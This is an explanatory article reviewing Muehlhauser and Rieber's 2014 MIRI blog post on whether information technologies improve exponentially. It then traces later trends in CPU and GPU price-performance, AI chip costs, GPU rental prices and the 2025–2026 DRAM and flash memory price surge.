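# Muehlhauser and Rieber's 2014 Review of Exponential and Non-Exponential Trends in Information Technology

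## What did the 2014 post claim, and what was it answering?

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* is a short article that Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber wrote in May 2014 for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They compare the popular claim that every information technology improves exponentially with the record for processors, memory chips and hard drives, and find that the record only partly supports it.

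MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on technical questions about AI systems smarter than humans. Muehlhauser was its executive director when he wrote the post. He left in 2015 for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He leads its funding of work on AI governance and international policy, according to its profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*. He wrote the post because he kept meeting people who had read certain bestsellers and come away believing that all information technologies show roughly exponential trends all the time.

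### What makes a trend exponential

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it grows or shrinks by the same percentage every year. Suppose one dollar buys 1 gigabyte of storage today and the amount grows by 41% a year. The dollar will buy 1.41 gigabytes next year, 2 gigabytes after two years, 4 after four and 8 after six, so the doubling time is two years. The tenfold time, or how long the amount takes to grow by a factor of ten, is about 6.6 years. At any constant growth rate, the tenfold time is about 3.3 times the doubling time, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 10. Storage per dollar is a measure of price-performance, which is how much computing, memory or storage one inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

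On an ordinary chart, this storage curve gets steeper and steeper. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 gigabytes is as tall as the step from 4 to 8. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage is multiplied by the same factor each year, so it rises by the same height each year and forms a straight line. If Q(t) = Q(0) × (1 + r)^t, then log Q(t) = log Q(0) + t × log(1 + r), and the slope of the line is log(1 + r). When the line flattens, the yearly percentage has fallen, even if the quantity is still rising, so memory can get cheaper every year and still leave its exponential trend.

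### The claims in the popular books

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the broadest claim. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace", including price-performance, capacity and rate of adoption. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he narrowed the claim to the basic measures of an information technology's price-performance and capacity, but claimed a closer fit, saying that these measures follow "amazingly precise exponential trajectories".

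Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs through per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. That contradicts Kurzweil's 2005 sentence taken literally, but not the 2012 version, since clock speed measures neither price-performance nor capacity. Memory capacity per dollar is a harder case for Kurzweil because it is the kind of basic measure that the 2012 version covers.

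Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler applied the idea more broadly in *Abundance* (2012). They named eight "exponentially growing fields", including nanomaterials, robotics and medicine. They argued that medicine is on an exponential path because almost every component of it is now an information technology. They reasoned the same way about farming methods that look low-tech, arguing that the fields behind them are information-based. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age* (2014), wrote that technical progress in general was "improving exponentially". They said batteries had progressed more slowly because they are chemical devices, not digital ones.

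All of this assumes that being digital is enough to make a technology improve exponentially. Memory chips are fully digital, so if their improvement can stop being exponential, we can infer very little about how fast medicine will improve from reclassifying it as an information technology.

Muehlhauser and Rieber complain that popular discussions of "exponential technologies" are so brief that readers cannot tell what "exponential" means. They did not set out to debunk these authors. They grant that exponential trends are surprisingly common, citing later work by the statistician Béla Nagy and colleagues, and that such trends are a good reason to distrust the instinct to dismiss futures that sound absurd. Their example is the iPhone, which would have seemed absurd to someone in the 1980s but was an affordable consumer good by 2014. They also accept that Kurzweil never meant the 2005 sentence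 literally, since he had discussed the breakdown in clock speed himself. However, they correct his chart of clock speeds, which relied on a 2002 industry roadmap for the years 2001 to 2016. Actual speeds fell well short of the roadmap.

### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Muehlhauser and Rieber illustrate the confusion with a decade-old dispute. In November 2002 the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, examined whether any of the many versions of Moore's law matched the data. The engineer Gordon Moore had observed in 1965 that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years and counted components on the most complex chips instead. Other people then turned the observation into a claim about processing power, later about whole computers, and finally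 about the price of computing. They usually gave a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever having given.

Tuomi applied a strict test for an exponential trend, which was whether the doubling time stayed constant. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had. Fitting trends to shorter periods, he found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 family, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The speed of Intel's processors in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) didn't rise steadily either, and after 1982 it stayed flat for about three and a half years. Tuomi calculates that over four decades,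 a one-year doubling time and a three-year doubling time give results that differ by a factor of 100 million.

The same transistor counts can also support the case for an exponential trend. Growth from 2,250 to 42 million is a little over 14 doublings in 29 years, or one about every two years. Moore's two-year rule, started in 1971, overshoots the Pentium 4 by only about 10 million transistors after nearly 19,000-fold growth, which is a very good forecast by most standards. An exponential would have given someone in 1971 a good idea of roughly how complex chips would be in thirty years, though it could have badly misled someone planning a product five years ahead.

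Tuomi's evidence on prices also contains an error that favours his own case. He cites estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concludes that the cost of computing did not halve every 18 months. But those are the doubling times for growth at the same rates. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months, so on these data 18 months was close to the truth for the 1990s. The corrected times still vary between periods, slightly more than Tuomi's did. Estimates also still differ by method, since the economist Ariel Pakes put the fall at only about 17% a year for 1995 to 2000.

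Tuomi returned to the subject in 2003. That August Tyler Emerson, in *Technological Acceleration*, circulated the announcement of a Stanford conference at which Kurzweil was to debate Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton. The topic was Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology tends to change ever faster. The post also quotes Kurzweil's written reply to Tuomi. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, he would have to conclude that two computers had never existed: the quarter-MIPS machine costing several million dollars that he used at MIT in 1967, and the 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. He professed to admire Tuomi's tenacity in trying to prove that the world of information technology is "flat (i.e., linear)".

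Kurzweil's comparison of two machines shows that MIPS per dollar grew very quickly on average, but not whether the growth was steady, which is what Tuomi had questioned. If "several million" means four million, MIPS per dollar grew about eight-million-fold in about 36 years, before any adjustment for inflation. That is about 23 doublings, or one every 19 months, and linear growth would not come close to it. But two points give only an average rate, since a straight line on a logarithmic chart can pass through any two points.

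Muehlhauser and Rieber conclude that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it very loosely. They point out that Tuomi never said the trends were linear and that nothing in his view implies it. The 2002 article supports them, since Tuomi writes there that technology had "without doubt" advanced rapidly. But he invited the misreading by announcing that Moore's law "never was valid," which some readers were likely to take to mean that little had changed.

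Kurzweil also used "exponential" loosely. Kurzweil (2006) said that information technologies double their power every year, then called the growth "actually double exponential", and then counted 24 doublings of MIPS price-performance since his arrival at MIT. He was there by 1967, which makes the average doubling time about 20 months. These statements can all be true if growth sped up, because the doubling time can average 20 months over four decades and have fallen to 12 months by the end. But the rate of double exponential growth itself rises exponentially, so the growth curves upward on a logarithmic chart and fails the strict test, as a slowdown also would. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined the possibility of such upward curvature using long data series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Many other people use the terms loosely too. According to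 Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, "Moore's law" often stands for the general idea that technology changes at an exponential or even faster pace.

Tuomi had a reason for insisting on the strict sense of "exponential". A strictly exponential quantity grows at a rate that depends only on its current size, like money in a fixed-rate account whose owner reinvests the interest. Anyone who accepts such a law for chips can forecast them without considering customers, finance or competing uses. In Tuomi's account, demand for chips had repeatedly run short, and each time a new product from outside the industry had revived it: first digital clocks and calculators, then larger computers, the IBM PC and the internet. Of exponential growth in the real world he wrote, "It usually ends when it starts to matter." The loose sense is fine for describing the past, but a forecaster goes wrong by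 extending a loosely exponential record as though nothing outside could interfere.

### The verdicts of 2014

Besides clock speed, Muehlhauser and Rieber assess trends in transistors per chip, computations per dollar, and the prices of DRAM, SRAM, and hard drives. DRAM is a computer's main working memory. SRAM is faster and more expensive, and is mostly built into the processor. Hard drives keep data when the power is off.

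| Trend | Verdict in 2014 | Cause offered |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Exponential until 2004, then broke down | Physics |
| Transistors per chip | Still exponential | The jump from single-core to multicore processors |
| Computations per dollar | Still exponential, but unclear for how much longer | None for the past; "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay switched off because of limits on power and heat, might slow it |
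| DRAM capacity per dollar | Almost precisely exponential for many years, then slowing | Manufacturing difficulties, in a textbook passage that they quote |
| SRAM capacity per dollar | Cost fell steeply from 1980 to 1990, more slowly since | None |
| Hard drive capacity per dollar | Exponential for about 30 years, then a price rise and comparatively flat prices | Floods in Thailand in October 2011, which destroyed factories |

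The standard behind these verdicts falls between Tuomi's and Kurzweil's. Muehlhauser and Rieber check whether the points stay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They tolerate some scatter, but stop calling the trend exponential once the line clearly bends. Tuomi would probably have objected even to their favourable verdict on computations per dollar, because it uses MIPS per dollar. By 2002 he considered MIPS ratings "quite irrelevant" as a measure of processing power, since one instruction can do far more work than another.

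Four of the six trends in the table had departed from exponential growth or slowed. That is enough for Muehlhauser's purpose, because "all information technologies, all the time" is a universal claim, and one clear exception refutes it. The post offers almost no evidence about how common the exceptions are. Muehlhauser and Rieber picked a few examples, gave no rule for picking them, and left a thorough survey to other investigators. They report no growth rates fitted to their data and no statistical test that would separate a real slowdown from noise. They provide the charts, links to the raw data, and their own judgement of the shapes.

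All six trends also concern computer hardware, so they test the premise that Diamandis and Kotler relied on but not their claims about medicine or robotics. The post appeared on the blog of an institute devoted to smarter-than-human AI, but Muehlhauser and Rieber never mention AI in it.

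## Has computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially?

Computing power per dollar has kept growing, but more slowly than the 2014 data suggested and at rates that depend heavily on the kind of chip. Growth has slowed sharply since the mid-2000s for the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that Muehlhauser and Rieber measured, while AI chips have improved much faster.

### Why clock speed stopped rising

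For about three decades, chipmakers raised clock speeds by shrinking transistors. They relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh explained that if engineers shrink a transistor's sides to about 0.7 of their length, twice as many fit on the same area. Each can switch 40% faster, and the chip as a whole draws no more power than before.

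The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the frequency. Under Dennard's rule, C and V both fall to 0.7 times their old values and f rises to 1.4 times its old value, so power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore uses the same total power. In the mid-2000s, voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If V stays constant while C and f change as before, the smaller transistor uses as much power as the old one. A chip with twice as many transistors then uses twice the power and gives off twice the heat from the same area.

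Makers could still shrink transistors, but they could no longer raise the clock speed at the old rate without overheating the chip. In 2004 Intel stopped focusing only on single-core designs and turned to multicore chips, which have several complete processing units (cores) working side by side. Its fastest Pentium 4 that year ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion cycles a second. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, reaches 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, an increase of about 2.5% a year.

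Kurzweil's chart does not show the break because he relied on the 2002 industry roadmap. When his book came out in 2005, anyone could already have checked the roadmap's first years against the chips on sale.

Transistor counts did keep rising. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, and the 2024 Blackwell chip from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has 208 billion, so the count doubled about every two years. This comparison slightly overstates the trend, because Blackwell combines two pieces of silicon in one package, each much larger than a Pentium 4. But a single piece has 104 billion transistors, which still gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

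Extra cores help only with work that a program can split up. The economists Coyle and Hampton show this in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) using the SPEC benchmarks, which test processors on real programs. SPEC's "speed" scores measure how long one task takes, and its "rate" scores measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. Improvement in the speed scores slowed around 2005, while the rate scores kept improving at roughly their old pace until about 2015.

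### The data behind "still exponential"

Muehlhauser and Rieber based their conclusion on millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar, using a dataset that Koh and Magee published in 2006 and extending it to 2014 with figures from hardware websites. They did not use Kurzweil's chart of calculations per $1,000 because they could not find his sources or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation.

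*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, re-examines these data. MIPS per dollar grew by 14.2 powers of ten in the 74 years from 1940, or tenfold about every 5 years. From 2000 to 2014 it grew tenfold every 4 years, or 77% a year. These rates seem to strongly support the verdict, but AI Impacts also noticed that the data seemed to decline sharply in the last few years and to cover only CPUs. If the decline was real, it came in the years that determine whether growth was "still" exponential, and a 14-year average could easily hide it.

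Other long series give similar averages, though some of them share data. The economist William Nordhaus found growth of 55% a year since 1940, which is also tenfold about every 5 years, but his figures and Koh and Magee's both came largely from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different dataset and found a tenfold increase every 5.6 years. The pace also varied a lot. In Nordhaus's data, growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% from 1980, so the trend would have failed Tuomi's strict test long before any recent slowdown.

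Coyle and Hampton's figures suggest that CPUs had fallen below the trend well before 2014. Their abstract dates the slowdown in falling computing costs to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet their CPU tables also show a large slowdown after 2005. The tables are easy to misread because their percentage rates are changes in a base-10 logarithm. A rate of 19.5 means that the cost falls by a factor of 10^0.195 each year, so computing per dollar grows by 57%.

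Converted in this way and averaged over four SPEC scores, the time for CPU computing per dollar to grow tenfold was about 5 years in 2000 to 2005 and 11 years in 2005 to 2015. For 2015 to 2022 it was 71 years. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because it includes one score, for speed at decimal arithmetic, on which computing became more expensive. Without that score, the time is about 26 years.

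Multicore chips did not prevent the earlier slowdown either. Even on the rate scores, which favour them, the time needed for a tenfold gain rose from about 4 years before 2005 to more than 9 years after. SPEC's sample leans towards expensive servers, so the record for home computers may differ. But on this evidence, Muehlhauser and Rieber's claim of "still exponential" was already doubtful for CPUs when they made it.

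### GPUs and AI chips

By then CPUs were no longer the cheapest way to buy computing. In 2017, AI Impacts found that recent prices favored graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and which developers use to train most AI models. GPUs are usually compared by FLOP/s per dollar, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second that one dollar buys. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the cheapest GPUs by this measure were improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Based on benchmark results and prices from the company Passmark, they were improving tenfold every 12 years.

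AI Impacts acknowledged that this work was messy. Its researchers repeatedly got implausible results and then looked for the errors that had caused them. They warned that this practice tends to leave in place the errors that make results look plausible.

In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew tenfold about every 8 years. Coyle and Hampton split the same data at 2015 and found that tenfold growth took about 7 years before that date and 12 years after it. The 12-year figure is close to what AI Impacts had found.

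In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighting each chip by how much they spent on it. Performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. But it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to the Blackwell generation. The data are a weak basis for a trend because they cover only twelve quarters and include one big jump.

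A longer comparison gives the same average improvement of 49% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, which came on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 37 times as cost-effective. Like Kurzweil's comparison of two machines, though, this one rests on only two points.

| Estimate | Hardware and period | Tenfold time | Growth over 12 years at that rate |
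|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, from the 2014 data | CPUs, 2000–2014 | 4 years | 1,000 times |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | 11 years | 12 times |
| AI Impacts, from Passmark's data | Best-value GPUs, to early 2017 | 12 years | 10 times |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 years | 29 times |
| Epoch AI | AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | 5.8 years | 120 times |

The last column covers 12 years, as long as the period from 2014 to 2026. Extending the MIPS trend over that period would have led to a forecast of 1,000 times as much computing per dollar. The increase would be 29 times at Epoch AI's 2022 rate and 10 times at the Passmark rate, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of 34 or 100, respectively.

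Part of the disagreement comes from number formats. A computer can store a number in 32 binary digits (bits), or less precisely in 16 or 8, and arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less computing. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have moved to shorter formats as new chips have supported them. In 2019 Asya Bergal of AI Impacts found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI distrusted the 1.8-year figure because it rested on nine data points, and found no significant difference between the 32-bit and 16-bit trends in its own data.

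Its estimate for 2023 to 2025 avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long is no faster. For a developer who can use shorter numbers, operations per dollar therefore grow by more than 49% a year.

The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU in each month, and every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories' decisions to buy better GPUs, rather than faster progress in the hardware. Performance per dollar also varies widely among chips on sale at the same time. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 18 times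 as much as Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance model for the Chinese market.

That gap comes partly from how Epoch AI set the prices. Google did not sell its chips, so Epoch AI used what Google paid to have them made, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Earlier studies mostly used launch prices, which may differ from what buyers pay. Passmark used the price at the time it listed a chip, when the chip might already have been several years old. All of these measures mix engineering progress with sellers' pricing decisions. I wouldn't trust any of them to give the doubling time to within a year, but none comes near the 1.2 years in the 2014 data.

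### Dark silicon and bigger wafers

Muehlhauser and Rieber qualified their verdict with two warnings. One was about dark silicon, which appears when transistors shrink faster than their power use falls. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues wrote in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013) that many researchers had expected the number of cores to grow into the hundreds or thousands. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (2011), the same team had combined models of transistors, single cores and multicore chips to estimate how much faster parallel programs could run.

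Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that, on highly optimistic assumptions, adding cores would make parallel programs 7.9 times faster over ten years, or 23% a year. On more realistic assumptions, they would run 3.7 times faster, or 14% a year. He said more than half of a chip might have to stay powered off in less than a decade. He thought economics might stop progress before physics did, since nobody would pay to develop smaller transistors that customers could not use.

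He was about right for CPUs. Coyle and Hampton's rate scores per dollar grew by 10% to 13% a year from 2015 to 2022, slightly below his lower projection. However, he projected performance, not performance per dollar.

Computing as a whole did better because of specialised chips, which Esmaeilzadeh had suggested as a solution. He said that a chip designed for one application can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a general-purpose processor, and he named GPUs as a compromise between the two. A specialised chip uses less energy for each calculation, so it can do more of them within the same power limit. Such chips suit AI well because training a model consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers. He also recommended "approximate computing", which accepts some errors in return for speed and lower energy use. The shorter number formats used in AI rely on a similar principle.

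Coyle and Hampton estimate that from 2015 to 2022, computing per dollar grew by about 21% a year for GPUs and about 9% a year for CPUs, even excluding the score on which CPUs got worse. Designers have also found ways to avoid large dark areas on chips. Semiconductor Engineering describes how they combine smaller chips, or "chiplets", each made with the manufacturing process that suits it. But programs that cannot run well on specialised hardware still benefit only from the slower growth in CPUs.

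The other warning concerned wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The standard wafer is 300mm across, and by 2014 plans for a 450mm wafer had stalled. The larger wafer would have had 2.25 times the area, and chipmakers hoped it would cut costs by 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chipmakers have stopped beating the 450mm drums*. They had wanted pilot factories by 2016 and large-scale production by 2018.

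Intel, the main backer of 450mm wafers, pulled back in 2014. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had already decided against them, and its former head of research, Shang-Yi Chiang, explained why in an oral history that SemiWiki describes. He had warned TSMC's founder in 2013 that 450mm would tie up too many of its researchers, while Intel could manage the effort more easily. He thought the main purpose of larger wafers was to let a big company squeeze out a smaller one. TSMC said publicly that it was prioritizing "advanced technology" instead, because an outright refusal would have looked backward.

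The companies' joint research programme then wound down. McGrath's *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (January 2017) quoted an industry analyst who thought 450mm was "probably dead for another five to 10 years". Nearly ten years later, the standard wafer is still 300mm, and the only 450mm factory has closed, according to the design-software company Cadence.

Losing 450mm wafers probably did little harm to the trend. Cadence cites cost models in which they save 20% to 25%. That one-off saving equals about 9 to 12 months of progress at Epoch AI's 2022 rate, and less in practice, because making the wafer is only part of the price of a chip.

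### The price of a chip and the price of access

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and rents rose sharply in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent on one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, the chip that dominated AI spending before Blackwell, went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computing from the same chip.

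H100 rental prices rose, although most people in the industry had expected cheaper computing from Blackwell chips to push them down. Demand from AI agents and from image and video generators grew faster than supply. Higher memory prices also made servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations.

Epoch AI estimates that the purchase price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Renting one continuously for a year at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600. That rent covers the server, electricity and building as well as the chip, but it also reflects how scarce chips are. When rents went up, costs rose for renters whose contracts ran out, but not for owners who had bought in 2025.

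Rents kept rising for much of the year. In September the cloud company Nebius announced its second increase in three months (KSL, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). By mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Advertised prices are a poor guide because, as SemiAnalysis points out, customers negotiate most rentals privately and providers seldom change their posted rates.

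In late November the evidence was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) showed the rent for Nvidia's B300 falling to $10.85 an hour in a week when rents for the cheaper B200 and the H100 rose.

Purchase prices may change too. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that starts in early 2027. If Nvidia raises prices faster than it improves its chips, performance per dollar will fall for buyers as well as renters. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year would not reflect that fall, because its data stop at the end of 2025.

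## What happened to the price of memory and storage?

On the whole, memory and storage kept getting cheaper for about a decade after 2014, but much more slowly than before. Then demand from AI companies, which also raised GPU rents, caused a memory shortage, and prices rose sharply. By September 2026 a gigabit of DRAM cost about as many dollars as it had in early 2010.

### Why DRAM stopped getting cheaper quickly

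Muehlhauser and Rieber supported their verdict on DRAM with a passage from a textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years, or 59% a year. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, or 41% a year. Between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or 19% a year. This is good evidence that the technology slowed, but it concerns the capacity of one chip, not capacity per dollar, because price also depends on competition and demand.

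A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as a small electric charge. During a read, the transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire, and a sensor detects a slight change in the wire's voltage. The charge is Q = C × V, where V is the voltage and C, the capacitance, is proportional to the area of the capacitor's plates. If engineers halve that area and change nothing else, they halve the charge, and the sensor may no longer distinguish the signal from noise.

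Chipmakers have kept the plate area up by making capacitors taller. Capacitors are now nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide and hold only tens of thousands of electrons (Patel, Wang and Xie, *Memory Mania*, 2026). Each further shrink weakens the signal and raises manufacturing costs.

They estimate that DRAM density has only doubled over the past decade. At its fastest, it grew about a hundredfold per decade, which matches Hennessy and Patterson's figure of four times every three years. The doubling time has therefore increased from 18 months to ten years.

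Now that better technology cuts costs so slowly, prices depend more on how many factories makers build and on swings in demand. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so makers cannot quickly increase supply during a shortage. Once a factory is running, its owner will keep selling chips at any price above the cash cost of making them, and a shortage tends to end in a glut. During the shortage of 1993 and 1994, demand for Windows PCs pushed prices up sharply. Makers announced about 50 factories in the next two years, and prices then fell by more than 60%. Prices rose again in 2010, 2017–18 and 2021.

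These cycles make the long-run trend hard to measure, because the result depends on where in a cycle the measurement starts and ends. The data points below come from Patel and colleagues for 2010 and from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* for later years. They cover different products and aren't adjusted for inflation, so they give only a rough picture.

| Date | Dollars per gigabit | Product |
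|---|---|---|
| First half of 2010 (peak) | 2.91 | PC memory module |
| November 2010 | 1.56 | PC memory module |
| 2018 (peak) | about 1.00 | Server memory module |
| October 2025 | 0.54 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip |
| September 2026 | 3.00 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip |

Patel and colleagues give $46.50 as the peak price of 2 gigabits of memory in 2010, but this is almost certainly the price of a 2-gigabyte module, which holds 16 gigabits. At $46.50 for 2 gigabits, a computer with 4 gigabytes would have contained about $740 worth of memory.

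From November 2010 to October 2025, the amount of DRAM that a dollar could buy grew about threefold. The gain had been five- to eightfold at an earlier low of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, but prices were already rising by October 2025. At Hennessy and Patterson's early rate, the amount would have grown about a thousandfold over those 15 years. Muehlhauser and Rieber were right that the trend had slowed, and it continued to slow.

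### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Makers sell most DRAM under contracts whose prices they regularly renegotiate with large customers. In February 2026 the market research firm TrendForce, in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, up from its previous forecast of 55% to 60%. Conventional DRAM excludes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM next to the processor in an AI chip.

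Prices had already jumped in late 2025, when Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) put the expected fourth-quarter rise at about 50%. DRAM revenue gives a fair idea of the price increases in the second and third quarters of 2026. It rose 59.5% in the second quarter on modest growth in shipments, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and another 24.5% in the third, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

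| Quarter | Price change on the previous quarter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | about +50% | Counterpoint's forecast |
| Q1 2026 | +90% to +95% | TrendForce's forecast, conventional DRAM |
| Q2 2026 | somewhat under +60% | Revenue and shipments |
| Q3 2026 | about +20% | Revenue and shipments |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to +15% | TrendForce's forecast, conventional DRAM |
| Q1 2027 | +5% to +10% | TrendForce's forecast |
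| Q2 2027 | +3% to +8% | TrendForce's forecast |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0% to +5% each | TrendForce's forecast |

The forecasts for 2027, compounded, imply that DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects the slowdown because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the volume customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can't absorb much higher prices. But less than two weeks before issuing these forecasts, TrendForce expected price rises to accelerate in early 2027, according to TechRadar. The outlook for supply is also uncertain. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, while industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two to three quarters.

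Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as high. TechRadar reported this alongside growth of about 4% in shipments, but that growth is on the previous quarter, as TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies. Dividing 4.69 by 1.04 to conclude that the average price rose by a factor of about 4.5 would therefore be a mistake, because it combines a yearly change in revenue with a quarterly change in shipments.

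In January, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected that DRAM production would grow 24% over the year. If shipments grew that much, the average price rose by a factor of 4.69 ÷ 1.24, or about 3.8.

Even a correct average price can mislead when the mix of products changes. Suppose a maker sells 90% of its bits at $1 and 10% at $4, for an average of $1.30. If the expensive share rises to 20%, the average rises to $1.60, although neither price has changed.

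The average for DRAM probably understates the price increase for buyers of ordinary memory. GamesBeat reports that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while conventional DRAM prices surged. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports that by the third quarter, revenue from DDR, the standard memory for PCs and servers, had grown sixfold in a year, while HBM revenue had not quite doubled. The price of a single product isn't affected by changes in the mix of products sold. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in the first table went from $8.70 to $48 in eleven months, a factor of 5.5.

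The shortage spread to flash memory, which keeps data without power and is the storage in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). TrendForce noted in February that makers were converting flash production lines to DRAM, which was more profitable. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that third-quarter flash revenue was about five times what it had been a year earlier, while makers had sold only 14% more bits. The average price per bit therefore rose to about 4.4 times its level a year earlier. This probably exaggerates the rise, because makers shifted their sales towards expensive SSDs for data centres.

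DRAM prices rose even as the cost of making each bit fell, according to TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026). It projects that DRAM makers will earn $1.6 trillion in operating income on $2 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2028, which would put their costs at a fifth of what customers pay. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) adds that making high-bandwidth memory reduces the supply of conventional DRAM, which worsens the scarcity. A chart of capacity per dollar would show a collapse in these years, although the technology kept improving slowly.

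TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. It forecasts that this share will reach 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%, which is hard to believe during a building boom.

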